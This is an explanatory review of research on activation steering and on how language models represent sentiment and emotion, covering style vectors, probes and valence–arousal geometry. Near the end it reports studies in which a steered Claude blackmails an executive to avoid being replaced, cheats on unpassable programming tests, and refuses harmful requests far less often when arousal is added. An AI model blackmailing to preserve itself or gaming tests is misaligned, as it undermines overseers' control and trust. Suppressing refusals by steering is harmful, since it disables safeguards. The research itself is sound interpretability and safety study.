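The search started with random values for z. The model computed the probability of each token in the sentence with z added to its activations, and gradient descent then changed z slightly to make the sentence more probable. After many repetitions, the researchers gave the model only z and a start-of-text token, and had it generate the most probable token at each step.

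This worked almost perfectly in the middle of the model. The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share and gives identical texts 100. Adding z at layer 6 scored 100 on sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. Adding it to the input embeddings scored 34, and adding it just before the output step scored 7. The method did worse on sentences with their words shuffled, and worse still on random tokens, so z must rely partly on what the model has learned about English rather than simply storing the sentence in its 768 adjustable numbers.

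A vector that reproduces a whole sentence has to carry its subject and wording as well as its tone. Consistent with this, the cosine similarities between these vectors correlated moderately with human ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning (a rank correlation of 0.52). To isolate sentiment, Subramani and colleagues computed vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then added multiples of this difference to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" stayed the same at multiples of 0.5 and 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. When they shifted sentences from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" turned into a repetitive string about bitter taste at 1.5 and into "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The method performed about as well as an earlier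 network trained with labels for this task, and remained competitive with similar networks with only 10 sentences per group.

In this experiment, the sentence's own vector already contains the subject matter, desserts, so the difference only has to change the opinion expressed about them. However, every new sentence needs its own optimisation. A chatbot that is about to answer a question has no finished sentence to optimise for, so anything in the added vector, including its subject matter, can affect what the answer is about.

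### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, avoided the optimisation altogether. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
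3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, token by token, and multiply the result by the steering strength λ.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at the start of that prompt, and let the model continue.

In one example, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered model continued it with a declaration of love. The procedure needs two short runs of the model and no labelled corpus, but the experimenter must choose the layer and the strength by trial and error.

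A vector built from a single pair of prompts includes every difference between them, so the subtraction can produce a topic vector as easily as a tone vector. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings" and added the result to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. "Love" and "Hate" are more closely matched, but they also differ in more than sentiment, because "love" suggests romance and "hate" doesn't suggest its absence.

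The published examples show what the method can do but not how often it works, because Turner and colleagues tried various pairs of prompts and printed the most compelling of three completions for each. Their systematic tests gave more modest results. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment.

| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
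| No steering | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 39.5% | 34.9% |
| Best competing method | 47.1% | 45.9% |

Steering also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model, rose from about 17 or 18 to 29, while the best competing method left it at about 17. These figures come from a revised version of the study, which first appeared as *Activation Addition* (2023). Turner and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim to state-of-the-art results in the revision. The vector clearly changes sentiment, but two words are little text to build it from.

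The obvious remedy is to use more pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs of examples, with one example in each pair showing a behaviour (such as giving a factual answer) and the other showing its opposite. Averaging should cancel the peculiarities of individual pairs. But someone has to write the pairs, since a collection of frightened Reddit comments, for example, doesn't include a calm version of each comment.

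### From pairs to whole corpora

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, dropped the requirement for pairs. They adapted both earlier approaches to labelled corpora and introduced the term "style vector" for the results. Let s be the target style and S∖s all the other styles in the corpus. A bar over a symbol means an average over texts. At each layer, the two kinds of style vector are:

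Training-based: v_s = z̄_s − z̄_S∖s

Activation-based: v_s = ā_s − ā_S∖s

The training-based version optimises a vector z for every text, as Subramani and colleagues did, and then averages. The activation-based version runs the model on every text, records the activation a and averages those, so it is a difference of means. Steering then adds a multiple of either vector to the activation for a prompt x:

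â(x) = a(x) + λv_s

Subramani and colleagues subtracted the average for one known style from the average for another. With six emotions, that would require 6 × 5 = 30 differences, one for each ordered pair, and the experimenter would need to know which emotion the text already expressed. Comparing each emotion with all the others combined requires only six vectors, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the starting style.

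The two versions also differ in that a trained vector z comes from making the model write a text, while an activation comes from having it read one. Konen and colleagues assumed that a model adapts internally to the style of its input, so its activations while reading angry text would also help it write angry text. This is plausible because the model learns by predicting how texts continue, but only steering experiments can confirm it.

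The formula uses one activation per layer for each text but doesn't specify which token it comes from. The choice of token could matter, since Tigges and colleagues found much of the sentiment information at commas and full stops.

### Why the average needs a contrast

It may seem simpler to add the average activation for the target style and subtract nothing. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explained why this works badly. A model's activations don't scatter evenly around zero. They share a large offset that has nothing to do with any particular text. In slightly different notation from theirs, the activation for text i is

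aᵢ = αᵢf + b + nᵢ

where f is the direction for the target property, αᵢ is how strongly the text shows it, b is the shared offset and nᵢ is everything else about the text. Over many texts, the nᵢ average out if they vary independently around zero. The average is then close to αf + b, in which b may be much the larger part. Jorgensen and colleagues estimated b by averaging activations over a sample of general training text, and subtracted it.

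They illustrated the difference with fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL. They listed the five words whose output vectors had the largest dot products with each genre's vector. Without the subtraction, all three genres had the same list, which began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With it, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering". The subtraction also helped when they steered a 6-billion-parameter model to perform simple operations, such as naming a country's capital. Average accuracy at one layer rose from 29.2% to 45.7%, although the subtraction didn't help at every layer.

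If every text in the target set is about a restaurant, the nᵢ don't average out, and the formula includes the restaurant topic in f. This was harmless for Jorgensen and colleagues, who wanted fantasy vectors to bring in magic, but it is a defect if the vector is meant to capture only a favourable tone.

Konen and colleagues' contrast does better in this respect, as a little algebra shows. Suppose the corpus has N texts with an overall average activation of ā, and n_s of those texts have the target style. If ā_S∖s is the average over all the remaining texts, then

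v_s = N/(N − n_s) × (ā_s − ā)

The style vector points from the average of the whole corpus to the average of the target style. Subtracting the corpus average cancels anything equally common in every class, such as the topic of restaurants in a corpus of restaurant reviews. Subtracting an average over general text would leave that topic in the vector, because general text is mostly about other things. However, subtracting the corpus average doesn't remove a topic that is more common in one class than in another.

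### How the contrast set changes the vector

With more than two styles, the researcher must also decide how much weight each of the other styles gets. The 2024 formula pools all the other texts, so a style with many examples counts for more. In the 2026 study of Diallo and colleagues, the formula first averages each style separately and then gives these averages equal weight:

v_t = ā_t − (1/k) Σⱼ ā_cⱼ

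Here t is the target style and c₁ to c_k are the k other styles. Diallo and colleagues used 53,994 GoEmotions comments in seven classes, the six Ekman emotions and a neutral class. The classes differ greatly in size, so the two formulas give quite different results. The table shows what the contrast for fear would contain under each formula. Fear has 814 comments and the other classes have 53,180 in total.

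| Class | Comments | Share of a pooled contrast | Share of an equal contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 19,440 | 36.6% | 16.7% |
| Neutral | 17,716 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Surprise | 5,839 | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Anger | 5,682 | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| Sadness | 3,622 | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Disgust | 881 | 1.7% | 16.7% |

Joy makes up 37% of the pooled contrast but 17% of the equal one. A simple example with two coordinates shows how this would affect the fear vector. The first coordinate is pleasantness, with joy at +1, neutral and surprise at 0, and the other four emotions, including fear, at −1. The pooled contrast averages 0.366 − 0.107 − 0.068 − 0.017 = +0.17, and subtracting this from fear's −1 gives the pooled vector a pleasantness of −1.17. The equal contrast averages (1 − 3)/6 = −0.33, which gives the equal vector −1 + 0.33 = −0.67. The second coordinate is 1 for fear and 0 for everything else, so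 both vectors have a value of 1 on it. General unpleasantness therefore outweighs fear in the pooled vector but not in the equal one.

This doesn't make equal weighting better for every purpose. It gives the 881 disgusted comments, and whatever subjects they happen to discuss, ten times as much influence as pooling does. If many of them concerned food, the equal fear vector would point noticeably away from food. The pooled vector would hardly be affected by this, but it would be influenced more by the subjects of the joyful and neutral comments.

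It is not entirely clear which contrast Diallo and colleagues used. Their formula and pseudocode both weight the classes equally, but in discussing limitations they write that they did not reweight the categories, so the vectors may partly reflect how frequent each emotion is in the corpus. That would be true of a pooled contrast, whereas with equal weights a class's size affects only how precisely its average is known. Perhaps they meant only that they made no adjustment beyond the formula. Anyone reproducing their vectors would need to know which contrast they used, because the two differ considerably for a rare emotion such as fear.

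### The corpora and the cost

Konen and colleagues tested their two methods on Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its activations have 4,096 numbers. They used three corpora in English:

| Corpus | Labelled texts | Styles | Usable trained vectors per layer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 542,000 | Positive, negative | 470 | 150 hours |
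| GoEmotions | 5,000 of 58,000 comments | Six Ekman emotions | 89 | About 100 hours |
| Shakespeare | 18,395 sentences in each style | Original, modern paraphrase | 491 | 150 hours |

The corpora differ in how well they separate style from content. Each line of Shakespeare is paired with a modern paraphrase of roughly the same meaning, so the two classes cover the same subjects. The positive and negative Yelp reviews are unpaired and describe different visits to different restaurants, so the method relies on averaging to even out the differences in content. GoEmotions is also unpaired, and its six classes may differ in subject as well as in emotion.

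Training took so much computing time that it limited the data. The researchers left out texts longer than 50 characters, capped each search at 400 rounds, and discarded vectors that failed to reproduce their sentence closely enough. They trained vectors only at layers 18, 19 and 20, which had worked best in a preliminary test. Even so, each usable vector in the Yelp run took more than six minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Recording activations for every text took at most eight hours per corpus, or at least 18 reviews a second for Yelp.

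The computation needed for training also affects what the trained vectors represent. They come from very short texts that the model could be made to reproduce, which for GoEmotions left only 89 of 5,000 comments. Konen and colleagues therefore compared the two methods on the same texts as well as on the full data.

### How well the activations classify style

Before steering with the vectors, Konen and colleagues checked whether the data they were averaging contained information about style. They fitted probes to predict a text's label from either its activation or its trained vector z, and measured the AUC, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

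On 10,000 Yelp sentences, activations gave an AUC of at least 0.97 at every layer shown from the third onwards, with a maximum of about 0.99. Probes on trained vectors did worse on both Yelp and Shakespeare. On Shakespeare they reached at most 0.80, while activations for the same sentences reached 0.96, so the difference wasn't due to the smaller number of texts.

These figures only weakly support choosing layers 18 to 20, although Konen and colleagues cited them as evidence for that choice. If the AUC is already 0.97 at the third layer, later layers can raise it by at most 0.03. The preliminary steering test is better evidence for the choice. Diallo and colleagues later added their vectors at all layers of a Llama 3 model.

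The results on GoEmotions were less clear. At layer 19, a probe on activations reached an AUC of 0.90 when it could use about 2,000 comments. On the 89 comments that had trained vectors, activations reached only 0.74, while the trained vectors reached 0.82. Layers 18 and 20 showed the same pattern. Konen and colleagues suspected that the small sample was responsible and called for further study. Their explanation seems right, because 89 comments are only about 15 per emotion, with fewer for disgust and surprise, and a probe with 4,096 inputs can easily fit chance patterns in so little data. The agreement among the three layers adds little evidence that trained vectors are better, since all three used the same 89 comments.

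The GoEmotions figures are also harder to interpret because there are six classes. Konen and colleagues reported a micro-averaged AUC, which normally pools every pairing of a comment and an emotion as a separate yes-or-no case. When some emotions are much more common than others, a classifier can score above the usual baseline of 0.5 without using the text, by giving every comment the same six scores, equal to the emotions' overall frequencies. With the proportions in Diallo and colleagues' counts, where joy accounts for 54% of non-neutral comments, such a classifier would reach a micro-averaged AUC of about 0.80.

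The 5,000 comments of 2024 may have had different proportions, so 0.80 is only a rough guide to the right baseline. Against that baseline, an AUC of 0.90 probably still reflects real information about emotion, though less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. The values of 0.82 and 0.74 may both be close to what the frequencies alone would give, in which case the apparent advantage of the trained vectors means very little.

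### What a high AUC leaves open

Konen and colleagues measured the AUC of probes, not of the style vectors themselves. One could compute a style vector's AUC by scoring each text with the dot product a · v_s. It may well be lower than the probes' AUC, because a probe's weights can cancel irrelevant variation between reviews, unlike a difference of means.

The probe may be detecting something other than style. The labels divide the texts by style, but any other difference between the classes can also help the probe classify them.

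The simplest possible explanation for the probes' accuracy is vocabulary. A list of words such as "delicious" and "awful" would sort many Yelp sentences correctly, and "thou" and "hath" would identify much of the Shakespeare. The high AUC at the third layer fits this explanation, since activations in early layers mostly reflect the words themselves. Word choice is part of style, so relying on it isn't necessarily a fault. But Konen and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a classifier that only counts words, so the results don't show how much the model's processing contributes.

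Differences in topic can affect both a probe's AUC and the style vector, even when the whole corpus is about restaurants. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews praise a particular dish, while only 30% of negative ones mention a dish because the rest complain about waiting times and rude staff. A probe that detected only whether a review mentions a dish would have an AUC of 0.80 without responding to praise or criticism. If mentioning a dish adds a vector d to the activation, the average for positive reviews contains 0.9d and the average for negative ones 0.3d, so the style vector contains 0.6d. Konen and colleagues saw food turn up in answers to unrelated questions when they steered with the positive Yelp vector. An AUC of 0.99 does not rule out this problem, because a difference in topic can itself raise the AUC.

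The source of the texts can be confused with their style in the same way. The Shakespeare corpus pairs texts that match in meaning, so the resulting vector should carry little subject matter. But all the originals come from one playwright and all the paraphrases from modern translators. A probe could separate them by spelling, punctuation or verse, and the AUC would be the same whether it had learned "Shakespeare", "early modern English" or "text from an old edition". The AUC was slightly lower here than on Yelp, and Konen and colleagues concluded that the difference between Shakespearean and modern English is harder to distinguish than sentiment. They may be right, but the comparison is unfair because the Yelp probe could also use differences in content.

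Testing a probe on texts where these other clues no longer match the labels would help to distinguish the explanations. One could test a probe fitted to restaurant reviews on headphone reviews, or a probe fitted to Shakespeare on the work of his contemporaries. If the AUC stayed high, the probe would have to be using something that the domains share. Konen and colleagues fitted and tested their probes within each corpus, so their figures show that the activations separate these collections of text, but not that they separate them by style.

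## Emotions: separate directions in a shared space

The probes of Konen and colleagues could often distinguish six emotions, but their accuracy doesn't show how a model arranges emotions. Each emotion might have its own direction, as sentiment does. Alternatively, a model might represent only valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is), so that every emotion is a point on a plane. Joy and contentment would then both be pleasant, but joy would have higher arousal. Psychologists have long described human emotions this way, as in James Russell's 1980 circumplex, which places emotions roughly on a circle around a neutral centre.

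A model can also give each emotion its own direction while using a plane of valence and arousal to represent what emotions share. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, with valence first and arousal second, and that anger is (−1, 1, 1) while fear is (−1, 1, −1). Anger and fear are at the same point on the plane, but they differ in the third coordinate, so their cosine similarity in the full space is only 0.33. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the difference between emotions lies on the plane.

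Researchers also have to specify what they mean when they say a model has an emotion. Suppose a user writes, "My sister is thrilled about her wedding, but I'm dreading it." A model may detect joy and dread in the text, attribute the joy to the sister and the dread to the user, and express something else, such as reassurance, in its reply. Evidence that a model does any of these things doesn't establish whether it feels anything.

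### Vectors for 171 emotions

In the most detailed study so far, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic examined the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every combination, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character feeling that emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

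The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean over all emotions:

v_e = ā_e − (1/171) Σⱼ āⱼ

This vector points in the same direction as the equal-weight contrast in Diallo and colleagues' formula. To reduce interference from other properties, the researchers also removed directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

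Every emotion had the same number of stories on every topic, so the topics cancel much better than they would in a collection like GoEmotions. The vectors can still encode events that go with an emotion, since a frightening story about a fence needs a threat. This is acceptable by the standard used earlier for domain bias, because the emotion requires such events.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors respond to emotion in other texts. In a large collection of documents, the passages with the highest values along each vector illustrated the matching emotion. They also wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a person whose dog died that morning. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, the vector for the implied emotion generally responded strongly. However, the "loving" vector responded to all 12 messages, including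 one about a break-in. Activations there evidently reflect both the user's message and the sympathetic reply Claude is about to write.

A stricter test varied only the number in the message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain." As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the value along "afraid" rose and the value along "calm" fell, which a simple count of emotional words could not explain. In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and asks for more of the drug. The value along "terrified" was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg in the later layers, but showed no clear difference in the early ones. Since the user expresses happiness, the vector must be tracking the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

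### How much of the space is valence and arousal

The vectors for similar emotions pointed in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness had a negative cosine similarity. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to all 171 vectors, the first component separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and the second roughly separated activated from calm ones. They compared these components with human ratings of valence and arousal for the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 psychological study.

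*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Google's Gemma-2-27B, a base model trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories following the same design.

| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation along the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
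| Variation along the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component's correlation with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component's correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

In both models, the first two components account for about 40% of the variation among the emotion vectors. Random differences between stories can't explain much of the remaining 60% or so, because each vector averages over 1,200 stories. The emotions therefore share a plane, but most of what distinguishes them lies outside it.

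The exact percentages depend on the list of words. For example, adding fifty words for shades of calm would change the components. Hollowell found that arousal is especially sensitive to the choice of words. When he recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer matched the second component. It also appeared there only in later layers. He therefore counted valence as replicated but not arousal, despite the nearly identical correlation in the table. With only 45 emotions, the confidence interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so its lower correlation is not clear evidence of a difference between the models.

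The grouping of emotions into families is also only partly stable. K-means with ten clusters produced recognisable groups in both models, including joy, anger and fear. In Gemma, however, about a third of the assignments changed when the algorithm started from different random values. The closest pairs were more reliable. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.987, so they point in nearly the same direction. There are therefore far fewer distinct directions than the 171 emotion words.

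Much of this geometry doesn't require processing context. Hollowell built the same vectors from Gemma's input embeddings, which represent each token identically wherever it occurs. These vectors already formed similar families and correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, presumably because of ordinary vocabulary in the stories, such as words for trembling or smiling. The correlation for arousal rose from 0.18 at the embeddings to 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the model, so later layers contribute more to it. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and regarded the geometry as a sanity check rather than a discovery. Their dose experiment is better evidence that a model infers the emotional meaning of a situation.

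In Gemma, Hollowell also tested whether the geometry holds in text that Claude did not write. On 723 documents that activated the vectors strongly, he measured how often each pair of vectors responded to the same tokens. This correlated with the pair's cosine similarity at 0.907. A high correlation is unsurprising, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will have similar dot products with almost any activation. If activations varied equally in all directions, the two measures would match perfectly whatever the vectors represented.

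Results from the same documents suggest caution in judging a vector by the words at which it peaks. At least 52% of the vectors had their highest value at a token with no conceptual content of its own. Even when a document contained the vector's own emotion word, the peak fell on it only 6.1% of the time. Tigges and colleagues had found sentiment represented at commas and names, so some of these peaks may summarize earlier text. Others may be responses to something unrelated to emotion.

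### Fitting the two axes directly

Nothing guarantees that principal components match valence and arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, fitted the two axes instead, in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters:

1. They computed a vector for each of 27 emotions in GoEmotions by averaging the activations at the last token of the comments and subtracting the average for neutral comments.
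2. They reduced these 27 vectors to their main principal components.
3. They asked the model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1, and averaged its answers over three wordings of the question.
4. They found the weighted combination of components that best predicted the ratings, and turned the arousal axis to a right angle with the valence axis.

The fitting method in the last step was ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

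‖Zβ − y‖² + c‖β‖²

where Z holds each emotion's position on the components, y holds the ratings, and c sets the penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because there are only 27 emotions, and unrestricted weights could fit chance patterns among them.

One component captured most of the variation in valence. In Llama's fourth layer, the first component alone correlated with the valence ratings at 0.89, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, so arousal seems to be spread over several smaller components. This agrees with the instability Hollowell found in Gemma.

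Plotted on the fitted axes, the emotions formed a rough ring, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. Sun and colleagues measured its roundness by dividing the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The scores were 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's emotions are clearly closer to a ring than to a disc. In all three models, the evidence for a plane is stronger than the evidence for a circle.

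The main weakness of the method is that the axes rest on the model's own ratings of 27 words. A model could have learned from psychology texts that anger is unpleasant and activated, and the regression would then fit directions to this knowledge. Sun and colleagues checked this by substituting human ratings, and the fit for arousal improved in all three models, reaching 0.95 in Llama. The valence axes from human and model ratings were nearly the same, with cosines above 0.90. For arousal, they report only that the cosines were above 0.65, so less than half of one axis's squared length might lie along the other.

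Llama's axes do less well on words that weren't used to fit them. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the axes and compared the projections with human ratings. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the lower figure to the lack of context, since how exciting a word is often depends on the situation. That is probably part of the reason, but an imprecise arousal axis would also lower the correlation.

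The valence and arousal axes are at a right angle inside the model, but their effects on the text are only partly separate. An automatic rater scored the tone of the steered output on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding valence raised the valence score by 0.75, and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.73. Adding arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but subtracting it lowered the score by only 0.16. Steering arousal left valence almost unchanged, but adding valence raised arousal by 0.49, nearly as much as adding arousal did. Sun and colleagues point out that people also tend to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing.

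Steering along the arousal direction also changed how often the model refused requests. Subtracting arousal raised the refusal rate on one benchmark from 20% to 86%, and adding it cut refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 87% to 5%. Random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues attribute the change to where words lie in the plane. Refusals rely on words like "sorry" and "can't", which lie in a different region from the words used to comply, such as "sure". Steering towards one region makes its words more likely, and the rest of the answer follows from how it begins. If that is right, an emotion vector can change a model's behaviour without anything resembling an emotional reaction.

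### The components that express an emotion

The earlier studies started with activations recorded while a model processed emotional text or words. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with emotional replies instead. They used 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and no explicit emotion words. For each of the 480 cases, they instructed Llama-3.2-3B to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust.

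The researchers recorded the activation at the last token before each reply and subtracted the average over the six emotions for the same case. This removes almost all of the subject matter, because every emotion appears with every scenario and outcome. The method also separates the expressed emotion from the emotion of the text, since the model has to reply angrily to good news as well as bad. When the researchers removed the instruction and added the resulting vectors in layers 11 to 20, 91.22% of replies to new scenarios had the intended emotion. Surprise had the lowest rate, at 67.71%.

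Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce these directions. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how strongly each one pushed the activation along the emotion's direction, and ranked attention heads by switching each one off and measuring how far the activation moved back. Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply reduced the value along the direction, and switching off many more had little further effect.

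The paper goes a little too far in taking this as evidence that the selected parts are necessary for emotional expression. The researchers chose the neurons because they contribute to the direction, so removing them was almost certain to lower the value along it. The test did not measure whether the replies became less emotional.

Their positive test is stronger. For each emotion, they assembled a circuit of neurons and heads, with an average of ten for each attention and MLP component. They then shifted only these towards their usual activity for that emotion. Without any emotional instruction, 99.65% of replies expressed the target emotion, including every reply for surprise. Asking for the emotion in the prompt worked in 98.96% of cases, so the gain was small. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, with manual checks.

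In the circuits for different emotions, the sets of neurons overlapped by only 0.056 on average, where 1 means identical sets, but the sets of attention heads overlapped by 0.454. Llama seems to use many of the same heads to carry emotional information to the reply, but mostly different neurons to give the reply a particular emotion.

Steering with the vectors works less well in Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5% for anger, sadness, fear and disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training blocks negative emotions. Prompting still produced all six emotions in 84 to 96% of cases, so Qwen could still express them. Steering the version of Qwen without assistant training would show whether that training is the cause.

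### Whose emotion the vectors represent

A single text can involve several characters with different emotions, such as the user and the assistant in a chat. To find out whose emotion their vectors represent, Sofroniew and colleagues used messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's. They compared values along the vectors at the end of the user's message, at the colon before the reply, and during the reply. Values in the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. The vectors thus seem to follow the user's emotion during the user's turn and the assistant's during its own. The test used only eight messages, so the exact figures mean little.

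The researchers next generated dialogues, choosing each speaker's emotion independently, and computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vector for a given emotion in the current speaker was nearly the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vector for the other speaker's emotion was nearly at a right angle to it. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names made almost no difference. Claude therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one, but the study found no direction specific to the assistant's own emotions.

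The model also links emotions to people who are only mentioned. When one sentence describes an anxious person and a calm friend, and a later sentence refers to the friend as "her", the vector for calm is active again at that word in the later layers, while the vector for anxiety stays low. Attention can retrieve the emotion from the earlier sentence, so the model doesn't have to represent it at every token in between.

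People, by contrast, usually stay sad for a while after bad news, even when they read something cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similarly lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or discusses an unrelated topic. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, its values were highest on passages with little discernible emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form a linear probe can't detect, but the study found no positive evidence of one.

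### Effects on choices

The activation of emotion vectors correlates with a model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Changing the vectors can test whether they affect the model's choices or only record what a text describes.

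They then added emotion vectors to the descriptions of half the activities. "Blissful" raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude had chosen half the time against a rival would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). General disruption would not easily explain such an orderly pattern, although the added vectors were large, at half the typical length of an activation.

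The experiment shows that the vectors affect stated preferences, but not why. The vector may put the assistant in a state that makes the activity attractive to it, or it may make the words describing the activity seem more pleasant. Since the researchers added the vector to the description, the simpler explanation is that the vector changed how the model evaluated the option.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in tests of misaligned behaviour. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that the company will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. With vectors 5% as long as a typical activation, adding "desperate" raised this to 72% and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%, while subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. In programming tasks whose tests no honest solution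 can pass, cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1, and fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range for "calm". For blackmail, the separate emotion directions matter more than the shared plane of valence and arousal. Valence alone can't explain the effects, since adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Arousal doesn't seem to explain the rest, because "desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant and agitated, yet subtracting "desperate" lowered the blackmail rate and subtracting "nervous" raised it.

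### Choices that depend on hidden valence

Steering usually changes the words a model writes, and the model may then react to those words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to rule this out in seven open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They built a valence vector from passages about four pleasant states, including contentment and relief, and four unpleasant ones, including distress and dread. In each session, the model visited two places six times each and wrote a few sentences about its experience on each visit. The places had meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers added the vector during every turn about one zone, then switched it off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in.

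Positive steering produced more pleasant descriptions and made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. To separate the text's influence from other influences, the researchers used the model's key–value cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute it. They had the model write all its descriptions without steering, then processed the same text again with the vector added only at the tokens about one zone, so only the cache differed between conditions.

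They measured preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same text without any steering. A value of m of 0.4 would mean that the model favours the steered zone by about 60 to 40. The difference rose with the amount of positive valence and fell with negative valence in five of the seven models. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect in this version of the test. When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in the five models, so valence wasn't simply making the steered zone's name more likely. Random vectors and vectors for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor had smaller effects.

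The earlier findings on sentiment may help explain the hidden effect. Pythia stored the tone of a phrase at a comma, and later attention heads read it from there. A valence vector added to the tokens about a zone could leave the same kind of record, which attention would retrieve when the model compares the zones. The model would then be acting on a hidden evaluation of the zone, whether or not that evaluation was related to the model's own state.

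Berg and Kaiser tested this by rewriting the visits so that a person called Maya made them. Steering her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits did, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. In another version, steering moved the model's predictions of what a third person, Sam, would choose at least as much as it moved the model's own choice, even though Sam had never been to either zone. When the model and Maya both visited the zones, it made some difference whose visits the researchers steered, but the valence mostly became attached to the zone rather than the visitor. This is strong evidence that the vector affects evaluation, but weak evidence that its own condition matters to the model.

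The link between valence and choice depends on training. In OLMo-2-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after training on example answers. It grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The valence direction hardly changed, so preference training seems to have taught the model to use a direction that already existed.

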